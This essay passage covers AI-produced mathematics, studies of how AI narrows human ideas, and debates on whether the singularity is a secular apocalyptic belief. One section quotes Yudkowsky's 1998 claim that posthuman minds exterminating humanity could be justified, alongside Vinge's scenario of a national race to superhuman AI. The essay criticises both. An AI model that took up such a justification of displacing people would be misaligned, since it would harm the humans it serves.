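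No one had found these solutions before, but it is less clear how many were new in kind. In August, Gowers (2026) noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that AI had solved nearly all of its most famous problems by finding counterexamples. That looks like exploratory creativity, because a counterexample is an object that the existing definitions already allow. By October, only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so the newer model could clearly find general proofs as well.

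However, the proportion of counterexamples is a poor guide to originality, because some counterexamples require an entirely new construction and some proofs only combine known methods. Gowers also found it hard to say what a counterexample is. Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that every odd number beyond some point is the sum of three primes. Formally, he refuted the claim that no such point exists, but nobody would call his theorem a counterexample.

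Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, thinks one key to the models' success is that they have absorbed all past work in mathematics, which no person can do. That should help most with combinational creativity. Vinge worried about a growing backlog of missed insights, and a machine that can draw on every published method is well suited to finding those that require only an unusual combination of existing methods.

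A new concept that proved worth studying would be better evidence of novelty in kind. *-Cohesive Rings*, an older post on the forum LessWrong, describes an algebraic concept that the post's author credits to an AI, although a person guided the work and selected the best results. The author thought it 95 per cent likely that by 2030 a reasonable journal would publish a paper on a topic chosen by an AI, with proofs written mainly by people. In OpenAI's release, by contrast, people supplied the problems and the model wrote the proofs.

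Many mathematicians doubt that their main job is to produce solutions. In September Tao (2026) posted *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself. They wrote that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying these ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists feared that producing answers ever faster would damage this process, and that ideas from AI "would never become fully alive" without people willing to develop them.

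Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, uses an example that doesn't involve AI to show how new mathematics can fail to spread. Shinichi Mochizuki published what he said was a proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, but most mathematicians have not been able to follow it. Even if the proof is correct, it has had much less influence than it should have. Its ideas would be new to history, but hardly anyone except Mochizuki understands them. Cohn accepts that AI solutions may contain important new ideas, but says they are often so messy and badly motivated that working through them is miserable.

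This could be a temporary fault. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), M. Levent Doğan questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without improving in other ways. He also points out that universities and journals rewarded mathematicians for output long before machines began to produce it. The other critic, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a landmark of twentieth-century algebra, fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb, yet mathematicians use the result. Nguyen holds that a true statement can be valuable even if nobody understands why it is true.

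Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it, partly because he thinks mathematicians differ in what they want. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others, himself included, want to understand in order to solve problems. For the second group, good explanations from machines would not replace the problem-solving they had lost. According to an article in Boston Review, Pierre Deligne, who did sign, chose his career when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". When a machine solves a puzzle first, the puzzle becomes less fun for everyone, just as Yudkowsky said that learning uses up fun.

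In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, Nestor Guillen (2026) suggests that mathematicians could instead greet a novel idea from a model with communal pride. That seems reasonable if the model built the idea from their work, though people may find it easier to be proud of a colleague's discovery than of a company's product.

Much may depend on what mathematicians reward. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving people academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", as they have received for new proofs. dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI makes the author about 50 per cent more productive, even though it can do some jobs in minutes that used to take hours. As long as doing mathematics includes understanding it, the speed of a human brain will limit the pace. dynomight still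 expects that people could go much faster than they do now.

In a report that Tao (2026) quotes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences is confident that people will remain essential for identifying promising questions, providing key ideas and developing understanding. The first two claims are predictions about what AI will be unable to do, and such predictions have held up poorly in 2026. The third is safer if it refers to human understanding, because nobody can understand a theorem for someone else, and a theorem proved by a machine is still new to a person who has not learned it.

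### Whether AI makes people's work more alike

A civilisation gets many of its new ideas from differences between its members. Suppose a mind has a 1 per cent chance of thinking of some useful idea. If a hundred minds think independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. If they are exact copies that start from the same information and think in the same way, the chance is still 1 per cent. People who all consult the same AI might come to think somewhat more alike, and researchers have tried to measure whether they do.

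Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, reanalysed experiments in which some people used ChatGPT to think of ideas and others used web search or nothing. The ChatGPT users' ideas were less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. In one task, people invented a toy that used a brick and a fan, and nine ChatGPT users independently called theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Only 6 per cent of the ChatGPT group's ideas were unique, compared with all of the comparison group's.

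AI can also make cultures more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food or festival, some with AI suggestions as they typed. A program correctly identified essays as Indian or American about 91 per cent of the time when people wrote alone, and about 84 per cent when they had help. Its accuracy fell mainly because the Indians who had help wrote more like Americans.

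*Generative AI and Creativity* (Niklas Holzner, Sebastian Maier and Stefan Feuerriegel, 2025) combines 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who worked with AI scored slightly higher on creativity, by 0.27 standard deviations, but their ideas were less diverse, by 0.86 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with AI was more creative than about 61 per cent of people without it, while a typical set of ideas produced with AI was less varied than about 80 per cent of those produced without it. Each person therefore has a reason to use AI even if the group would have a wider range of ideas without it.

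Not every experiment has found the same effect. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people example ideas before asking for their own. They then used some of the answers as examples for later participants, so that the ideas could evolve. When many of the examples came from AI, the ideas became more diverse, though no more creative. The results may differ because these participants had to think of their own ideas after seeing the AI's, whereas somebody who asks a chatbot for an answer can just accept it.

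There are signs of narrowing outside the laboratory too. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI research covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower, and was associated with 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. The study can't show that AI caused all of this. Ambitious scientists may have adopted AI sooner. AI also works best in fields with plenty of data, which would draw research towards those fields even if every scientist stayed as original as before.

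Using models from different companies might not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so the models are less independent than their number suggests.

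Most of these experiments used models that are at least two years old, and they measured short tasks such as inventing a toy. They are weak evidence about superhuman minds, which could notice that they were repeating one another and correct it. A million copies of one mind would start with even less variety than a million people using the same chatbot. But whoever made the copies could easily give each one different memories, tastes and problems to work on if they wanted the copies to disagree.

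## Whether the singularity is a new idea of history or an old religious one

Scholars disagree about whether the idea of the singularity is new. Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a theorist of history, thinks it belongs to a way of understanding historical change that became common only after the Second World War. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks some of its best-known advocates have put an ancient Jewish and Christian hope into scientific language. Both want to explain how people imagine the future, so neither argument depends on whether a singularity will happen.

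### Why history needs a future

Simon (2018) argues in *History Begins in the Future* that people can't have a concept of history without some vision of the future. When people say that something has a history, they mean that it changes over time, and change is possible only if the future can differ from the present. Anyone who rethinks the idea of history, change or the future therefore has to rethink the other two.

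He supports this by imagining that change had stopped. Historians would then have a single story about how things reached their final state, and nothing could make them revise it. That goes too far, because they could still find lost letters or notice old mistakes. But it is easy to accept the weaker claim that people's expectations affect which parts of the past seem important. Historians have paid much more attention to past climates, for example, since people began to worry about global warming.

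According to Simon, the philosophers of the Enlightenment put the first such package together. The Marquis de Condorcet divided history into ten epochs, the last of which was the future progress of mankind. The earlier epochs mattered to him because they led to the last one. In histories of this kind, a single subject, such as humanity or reason, lasts from beginning to end. It changes in stages, and in the future it fulfils a potential it always had.

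The singularity doesn't fit this pattern. Simon calls it an "unprecedented change", meaning that a new subject appears that could not have developed from any past condition. A tadpole and the frog it becomes are the same animal, but a cuckoo that hatches in a warbler's nest and pushes out the eggs has not developed from a warbler. Superhuman machines would likewise take over the leading role in history without being a later stage of humanity. Vinge had a similar thought in 1993, when he wrote that the problem was not simply that humankind would leave the centre of the stage, but also that the singularity contradicted "our most deeply held notions of being".

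Simon thinks people who expect to be replaced in this way also need a different picture of the past, because nobody can make sense of something unconnected to anything familiar. He proposes that they think of all history as a series of unprecedented changes, in which one subject after another appears and gives way to the next. Their replacement would still be new, but they would know what kind of event it was.

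He also counts nuclear war and climate catastrophe as unprecedented changes, but they fit his definition much less well than the singularity does. A nuclear war that killed everyone would end human history without bringing a new subject into existence.

His evidence that this vision is now "practically everywhere" is also weak. He points to films such as *Her* and *Ex Machina*, experiments with humanoid robots, and the debate after Elon Musk tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. These examples show that many people think about superhuman machines, but not that they think of them as beings without an origin. In both films a company builds the machine, so the audience could just as easily see it as humanity's latest invention.

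### Presentism and the end of history

The French historian François Hartog thinks people in the West have largely stopped looking to the future. He calls the way a society relates past, present and future its "regime of historicity". In the modern regime, people expected the future to improve on the present. Hartog argues that after the fall of the Berlin Wall this regime gave way to "presentism", in which the present dominates both past and future. People still worry about new technology and environmental damage, but he thinks they respond mainly with precautions, which extend the present into the future.

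Simon, in *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019), replies that Hartog focused too narrowly on politics. Utopian hopes have faded in politics, but people who discuss AI, genetic engineering or settlements on Mars expect a very different future, and they don't all expect a catastrophe. Avoiding a catastrophe would not keep things as they are, because a world that had built superhuman machines safely would still be changed by having them. Simon adds that a society that truly expected no change would have no sense of historicity at all, and so could not have a presentist regime of historicity.

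Hartog could answer that expecting a different future is not the same as having one to work for. Condorcet's readers could try to bring about his tenth epoch because he had told them roughly what it would be like. People who accept Vinge's stronger claims about unpredictability have nothing comparable to aim at, and Vinge said these claims made long-term thinking impractical. They might expect enormous changes and still base all their decisions on the present. So Simon seems right that many people expect radical change, but this doesn't entirely refute Hartog.

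In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama gave a different reason for expecting no more large changes, arguing that nobody could improve on the ideal of liberal democracy. Wars and elections would continue, but the development of political ideals was complete. Simon objects that Fukuyama kept the Enlightenment's idea of history and merely declared that humanity had reached the last stage. The singularity is different because it involves a subject that doesn't appear in Fukuyama's story.

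Fukuyama later changed his mind because of technology. Simon quotes a 2002 book in which Fukuyama accepted that history cannot end unless modern science and technology end too. His main fear was that biotechnology would alter human nature and move people into a "posthuman" stage of history. Simon thinks Fukuyama concedes too little, since he treats the posthuman as one more stage of the same process. Still, Fukuyama clearly revised his view of history because his view of the future had changed, as we would expect from Simon's package.

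Some versions of the singularity, however, would end history much as Fukuyama first described. Under Bostrom's track hypothesis, a superintelligence changes the world greatly, moving it towards whatever arrangement its makers' values favour, and then keeps it there.

### Better humans, or something better than humans

Transhumanists often describe themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment. Bostrom traces their ideas to its rational humanism, and Max More keeps its belief in progress but drops the assumption that progress is inevitable. On the *Journal of the History of Ideas* blog, Simon argues that transhumanists misunderstand their own project, because Enlightenment thinkers wanted the betterment "of" the human condition, mostly through better political institutions, while transhumanists want something better "than" the human condition.

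He finds both aims in the *Transhumanist FAQ*, a statement of the movement's views. One of its two definitions of transhumanism includes improving the human condition through applied reason, and the other includes technologies for overcoming fundamental human limitations.

This distinction is clear at the extremes but not in between. A drug that prevented dementia would improve human life, and a mind that could merge with a thousand others would probably no longer be human. But a long series of improvements like the drug might produce a being that was no longer human, and nobody could say which step had made the difference. Transhumanists who want both kinds of change may therefore be less confused than Simon suggests.

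Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied mainly American writing since the 1960s about nanotechnology, superintelligence and cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. She found that transhumanists expect a transition with both continuity and radical change. She distinguishes three versions of the posthuman future, which seem to correspond to three liberal ideas about what drives history:

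- In the Promethean version, individuals use technology to remake themselves with unlimited freedom.
- In the spontaneous version, markets put people's scattered knowledge in order without anybody directing the result.
- In the scalar version, people rationally add up the interests of individuals over the very long term.

Alexander Chislenko's ideal posthuman world, described in the 1998 debate, is a good example of the spontaneous version. It was a "free-market Society of Mind" in which agents with diverse goals coordinated without coercion. The agents would be nothing like present humans, but they would live by principles familiar to an American libertarian of the 1990s.

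Taillandier's findings create a difficulty for Simon. Even if posthumans replaced humans, the liberty, markets and welfare that transhumanists imagine for them would come from postwar liberalism. She also finds that all three versions appear interested in a superior, "cosmic" realisation of human destiny. Realising a destiny is very close to fulfilling a potential, which Simon treats as a mark of the older idea of history. He could reply, as he does about the Enlightenment, that transhumanists describe themselves wrongly. But his subject is how people perceive the future, so he can't easily set aside what transhumanists say about it.

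In *Strange Futures, New Subjects*, the historian Riebeling (2021) called Simon's book groundbreaking but wrote that it leaves theorists of history with questions about continuity and rupture.

### Vinge's precedents

Vinge also looked for continuity. When he asked in 1993 what would happen a month or two after the singularity, he wrote that he had only analogies to offer, and he gave the rise of humankind. Simon could add this earlier replacement to his series, but it doesn't meet his definition, because humans descended from other apes over millions of years, too gradually for any generation to notice. A superhuman mind that had learned from human writing would be even more obviously connected to what came before it.

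In the same paper, Vinge wrote that the world after the singularity would fit "the larger tradition of change and cooperation", which might be older than life itself. He was thinking partly of the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had speculated that living chemistry first developed as an adjunct to growing crystals and only later could exist independently. He also cited the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that partnership between organisms is a major force in evolution. Her best-known example is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that releases energy from food. Its ancestors were free-living bacteria that came to live inside another cell.

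The resulting cell was a new kind of organism that came from both partners and wasn't simply a later stage of either. Vinge hoped for something like this when he wrote about intelligence amplification, in which people and machines would become superhuman together. Neither Condorcet's single lasting subject nor Simon's subject without a past describes such a case well.

Chislenko argued that changing a familiar thing beyond recognition, even by improving it, looks much like destroying it, and he called this "death forward". His solution was for people to think of themselves as processes instead of fixed things. A process can continue even when nothing in it stays the same, as a language does over a thousand years. Whether humanity survives a singularity or a new subject replaces it may then depend on how people choose to describe the same events.

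Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment in the 1998 debate looks even more like an Enlightenment history. He wrote that intelligent races throughout the cosmos pass through savagery, civilisation and science into singularity, unless they destroy themselves first. Condorcet also divided history into stages of progress, though Yudkowsky allowed that the last stage might not include any people.

### Techno-transcendentalism

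Several commentators in 1998 had a different reason for thinking the singularity was an old idea. David Brin placed it in a long tradition of hopes for a higher state of being. For most of history, he wrote, people had tried to reach this state through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. In the last century others had tried knowledge and skill, an approach Brin called "techno-transcendentalism".

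Brin's examples included Marxists and Freudians, who expected general happiness to increase once people applied the correct theory of society or of the mind. Eugenicists hoped to improve the human species, and Brin thought genetic engineering had revived their dream. In the 1950s enthusiasts promised that nuclear power would be too cheap to meter, and in the 1970s and 1980s others were similarly passionate about space colonies. By 1998 some expected encryption and anonymity to bring everyone perfect freedom and privacy. Brin noticed that such hopes often came with contempt for existing society, which he said was often unkind to bright philosophers and nerds.

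Many of these technologies arrived without bringing the new level of existence. Nuclear plants now supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, but people still pay for it by the unit. Most messages on the Internet are encrypted, but their senders don't have perfect freedom. Brin's history is therefore better evidence against the promise of transcendence than against the prediction that a particular machine will work.

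Brin nevertheless thought a singularity highly likely, because "The alternative is simply too awful to accept." He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that people would either become much wiser or destroy themselves. This may be a good reason to hope for a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one will happen, and Brin had just warned against this sort of thinking.

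In his reply, Vinge called self-destruction quite plausible. He also suspected that he had taken up the subject because he hoped logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". He thought researchers who denied any such bias were at least deceiving themselves.

Max More agreed that the idea had a religious appeal. He wrote that it combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". Millenarians expect a perfect age to begin soon, usually after a sudden upheaval. He did not think this appeal refuted the idea, but he thought it made especially critical examination necessary, and he gave reasons for doubting that change would be abrupt.

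Anders Sandberg worried more about how the religious form affects discussion. Damien Broderick quoted him as saying that transcension was the most dangerous version of the singularity because it was the most overwhelming. Many discussions of it ended when somebody said that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, just as believers end an argument by saying "It is the Will of God". Sandberg also thought people who saw the singularity as destiny were likely to feel helpless.

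Yudkowsky's comment came closest to what Sandberg feared. He called the final stage of the singularity the "Techno-Rapture" and said his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity. He wrote that if posthuman minds exterminated people, they would have reasons so compelling that the victims would agree if they were equally intelligent. Believers have often said something similar about God's reasons for allowing suffering. Yudkowsky later abandoned the idea that a superintelligence would be good by default and became one of the best-known people warning that it might kill everyone.

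### Geraci's comparison

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) made the religious comparison more exact by identifying three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism and finding a counterpart to each in popular books about robotics and AI.

| Early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism | Popular books about robotics and AI |
|---|---|
| Believers feel alienated in a world where evil seems to be winning | Bodies frustrate people because they learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
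| God will establish a heavenly new world | Intelligent machines will create a virtual world |
| Believers will live there in purified bodies | People will live there as software after copying their minds into machines |

Geraci's main examples are Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. In their books, evolution has roughly the role that God has in the religious texts, since both writers expect it to carry people beyond their bodies. Geraci told AI and Faith, a website about religion and technology, that the match was closest with Protestant ideas of history and salvation. For a later book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life.

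The comparison fits Kurzweil well. He expects people to merge with machines that multiply their intelligence, and he wrote that the universe would then wake up. The comparison fits Vinge much less well, because he didn't complain much about having a body and thought the posthuman era could be "pretty bad", with physical extinction perhaps not the most frightening possibility. He also imagined minds as capable as ours working as components of larger ones. Some would only process signals, and others would be so single-minded that a person like them today would end up in a mental hospital. He admitted that he would sometimes be more comfortable looking back at all this from a thousand years away.

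In an extract that ThePrint published from his book *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, Geraci says a story about the end of the world is eschatological, but is apocalyptic only if a new and better world follows. He thinks people often mislabel Hollywood disaster films as apocalyptic. By that standard, Vinge's singularity is eschatological, since it ends the human era without guaranteeing anything better.

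Some of Vinge's best case sounds religious. He imagined a time without end "where we can truly know one another and understand the deepest mysteries", which recalls St Paul's promise that believers will one day know as fully as God knows them. But in the next sentence he wrote that, from another angle, this was a lot like his worst case. Minds that really knew one another might merge, leaving no separate person to enjoy the knowledge. In 1998 he wrote more generally that "radical optimism has apocalyptic endpoints".

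### What the resemblance proves

Even if the idea of the singularity matched a religious one perfectly, that would not show that the singularity won't happen. Johannes Kepler was looking for the musical harmonies that he thought God had built into the heavens when he found his third law of planetary motion, and the law is correct. Alchemists hoped for centuries to turn other metals into gold, and physicists have since done it, though only in tiny amounts that cost far more to make than they are worth.

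The origin of a belief affects how much other people should learn from the fact that someone holds it. Suppose you think the singularity has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and then find that an intelligent engineer is convinced of it. Suppose also that such engineers find the hope so appealing that they would be convinced 50 per cent of the time even if the singularity were not coming, and 60 per cent of the time if it were. The engineer's belief should raise your estimate only to about 12 per cent. The engineer's arguments might raise it much further, but you would have to examine them yourself.

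Geraci's *Engineering Prophecies* discusses a more direct objection. No apocalyptic vision has yet come true, so people might reasonably doubt the latest one. Kurzweil and Moravec can answer that, unlike earlier prophets, they can point to actual technological achievements that seem to lead towards what they predict. The strength of this answer depends on how well those achievements support each prediction. Faster computers support the claim that machines will become more capable, but they are little evidence that anyone will live for ever.

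A more useful comparison is how people respond when a predicted date passes. The American preacher William Miller convinced thousands of people that Christ would return by 1844, and his followers eventually settled on 22 October. When nothing happened, some of them decided that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could see it. People who can reinterpret a prediction this way never have to admit that it failed. Vinge's predicted period ends in 2030, and his definition requires minds that surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension. If no such minds exist by then, his supporters would have to change his definition to claim that the singularity had quietly begun.

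Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable. Vinge felt a strong emotional sympathy with this view, and he thought that sympathy was a reason to be very careful. He wrote that pairing "Good Thing" with "Inevitable Tide of Time" had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true.

The claims that a change is inevitable and that it is good make each other more persuasive. If a change is inevitable, opposing it is useless, and if it is also good, there is no reason to oppose it. Marxists said the revolution was both. When people object that nobody should have to work for something inevitable, believers can answer that they are helping it come sooner. Yudkowsky wore T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005" and explained that this was a target date, not a prediction.

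Vinge added that such a pair of claims is sometimes true. He advised people to compare events with the scenarios they had imagined and to take part as constructively as possible.

Vinge had not always been so cautious about inevitability. In 1993, he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because competition would defeat any attempt to forbid it. But he claimed only the inevitability half of the combination, since he thought the result might be terrible. He also gave a reason that people can check, which an appeal to destiny does not offer. The reason isn't conclusive. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, for example, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since, although a cloned person would bring much less advantage than a superhuman machine.

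Believing that a singularity is inevitable can also help bring it about. In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge imagined two countries with military programmes to build a superhuman mind, each convinced that whoever succeeded first would win for good. As their spies reported the other side's progress, both would hurry, until the race came down to a few hours in which they took very large risks. He thought this might cause human extinction. The countries could race this way without wanting a singularity, as long as each believed the other was about to have one.

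### Whether both readings can hold

Simon rejects the religious reading in general terms. The philosopher Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that the Enlightenment's idea of progress was a secular version of Christian hopes about the end of time. If Löwith was right, the singularity could have inherited a religious form even from thinkers who rejected religion. Simon considers this reading a typical case of what he calls domestication, in which historians make something new seem familiar by finding its roots in the distant past. He says the same of histories that trace the wish for robots to the Middle Ages.

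Domestication is a real danger, because almost anything resembles something older if a historian describes it vaguely enough. A list of medieval automata also wouldn't help anyone decide what to do about a superhuman machine. But if Simon counts every discovery of a precedent as domestication, no evidence about the past could ever show that he was wrong. Geraci's evidence is also hard to dismiss in this way, because it concerns how people now imagine the future, which is what Simon set out to explain.

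The two readings differ on who would exist after the break and whether another break could follow. In Jewish and Christian apocalypses, God saves the same people who suffered before, and their new life is final. In Simon's series, a new subject replaces the old one and will eventually give way to another.

| Account | Who carries on | Whether another break follows |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet's ten epochs | Humanity, improved | No break is needed |
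| Jewish and Christian apocalypse | The saved, in new bodies | No |
| Kurzweil's six epochs | People who have merged with their machines | None after the sixth |
| Yudkowsky in 1998 | Posthuman minds, perhaps without people | None described |
| Vinge's strong superhumanity | Selves that merge, divide and grow | Possibly, since minds have to keep growing |
| Simon's unprecedented change | A new subject | Yes, repeatedly |

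Both readings can therefore be right about different writers. Geraci's explains why Kurzweil's version feels like a promise of salvation, and why people may believe in it more firmly than the evidence warrants. Simon's explains why it is hard to see machines replacing people as progress, even for someone who thinks the machines would be better. Explaining Yudkowsky's comment takes both readings, because he welcomed the end of the present world in religious terms but didn't expect it to save anyone in particular.

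Vinge is harder to classify. He ended his 1993 paper by agreeing with Freeman Dyson that a mind becomes God once it is too great for people to understand. A God defined this way need not be good, have made the world or care about people, so someone could believe such a mind was coming without hoping for salvation.
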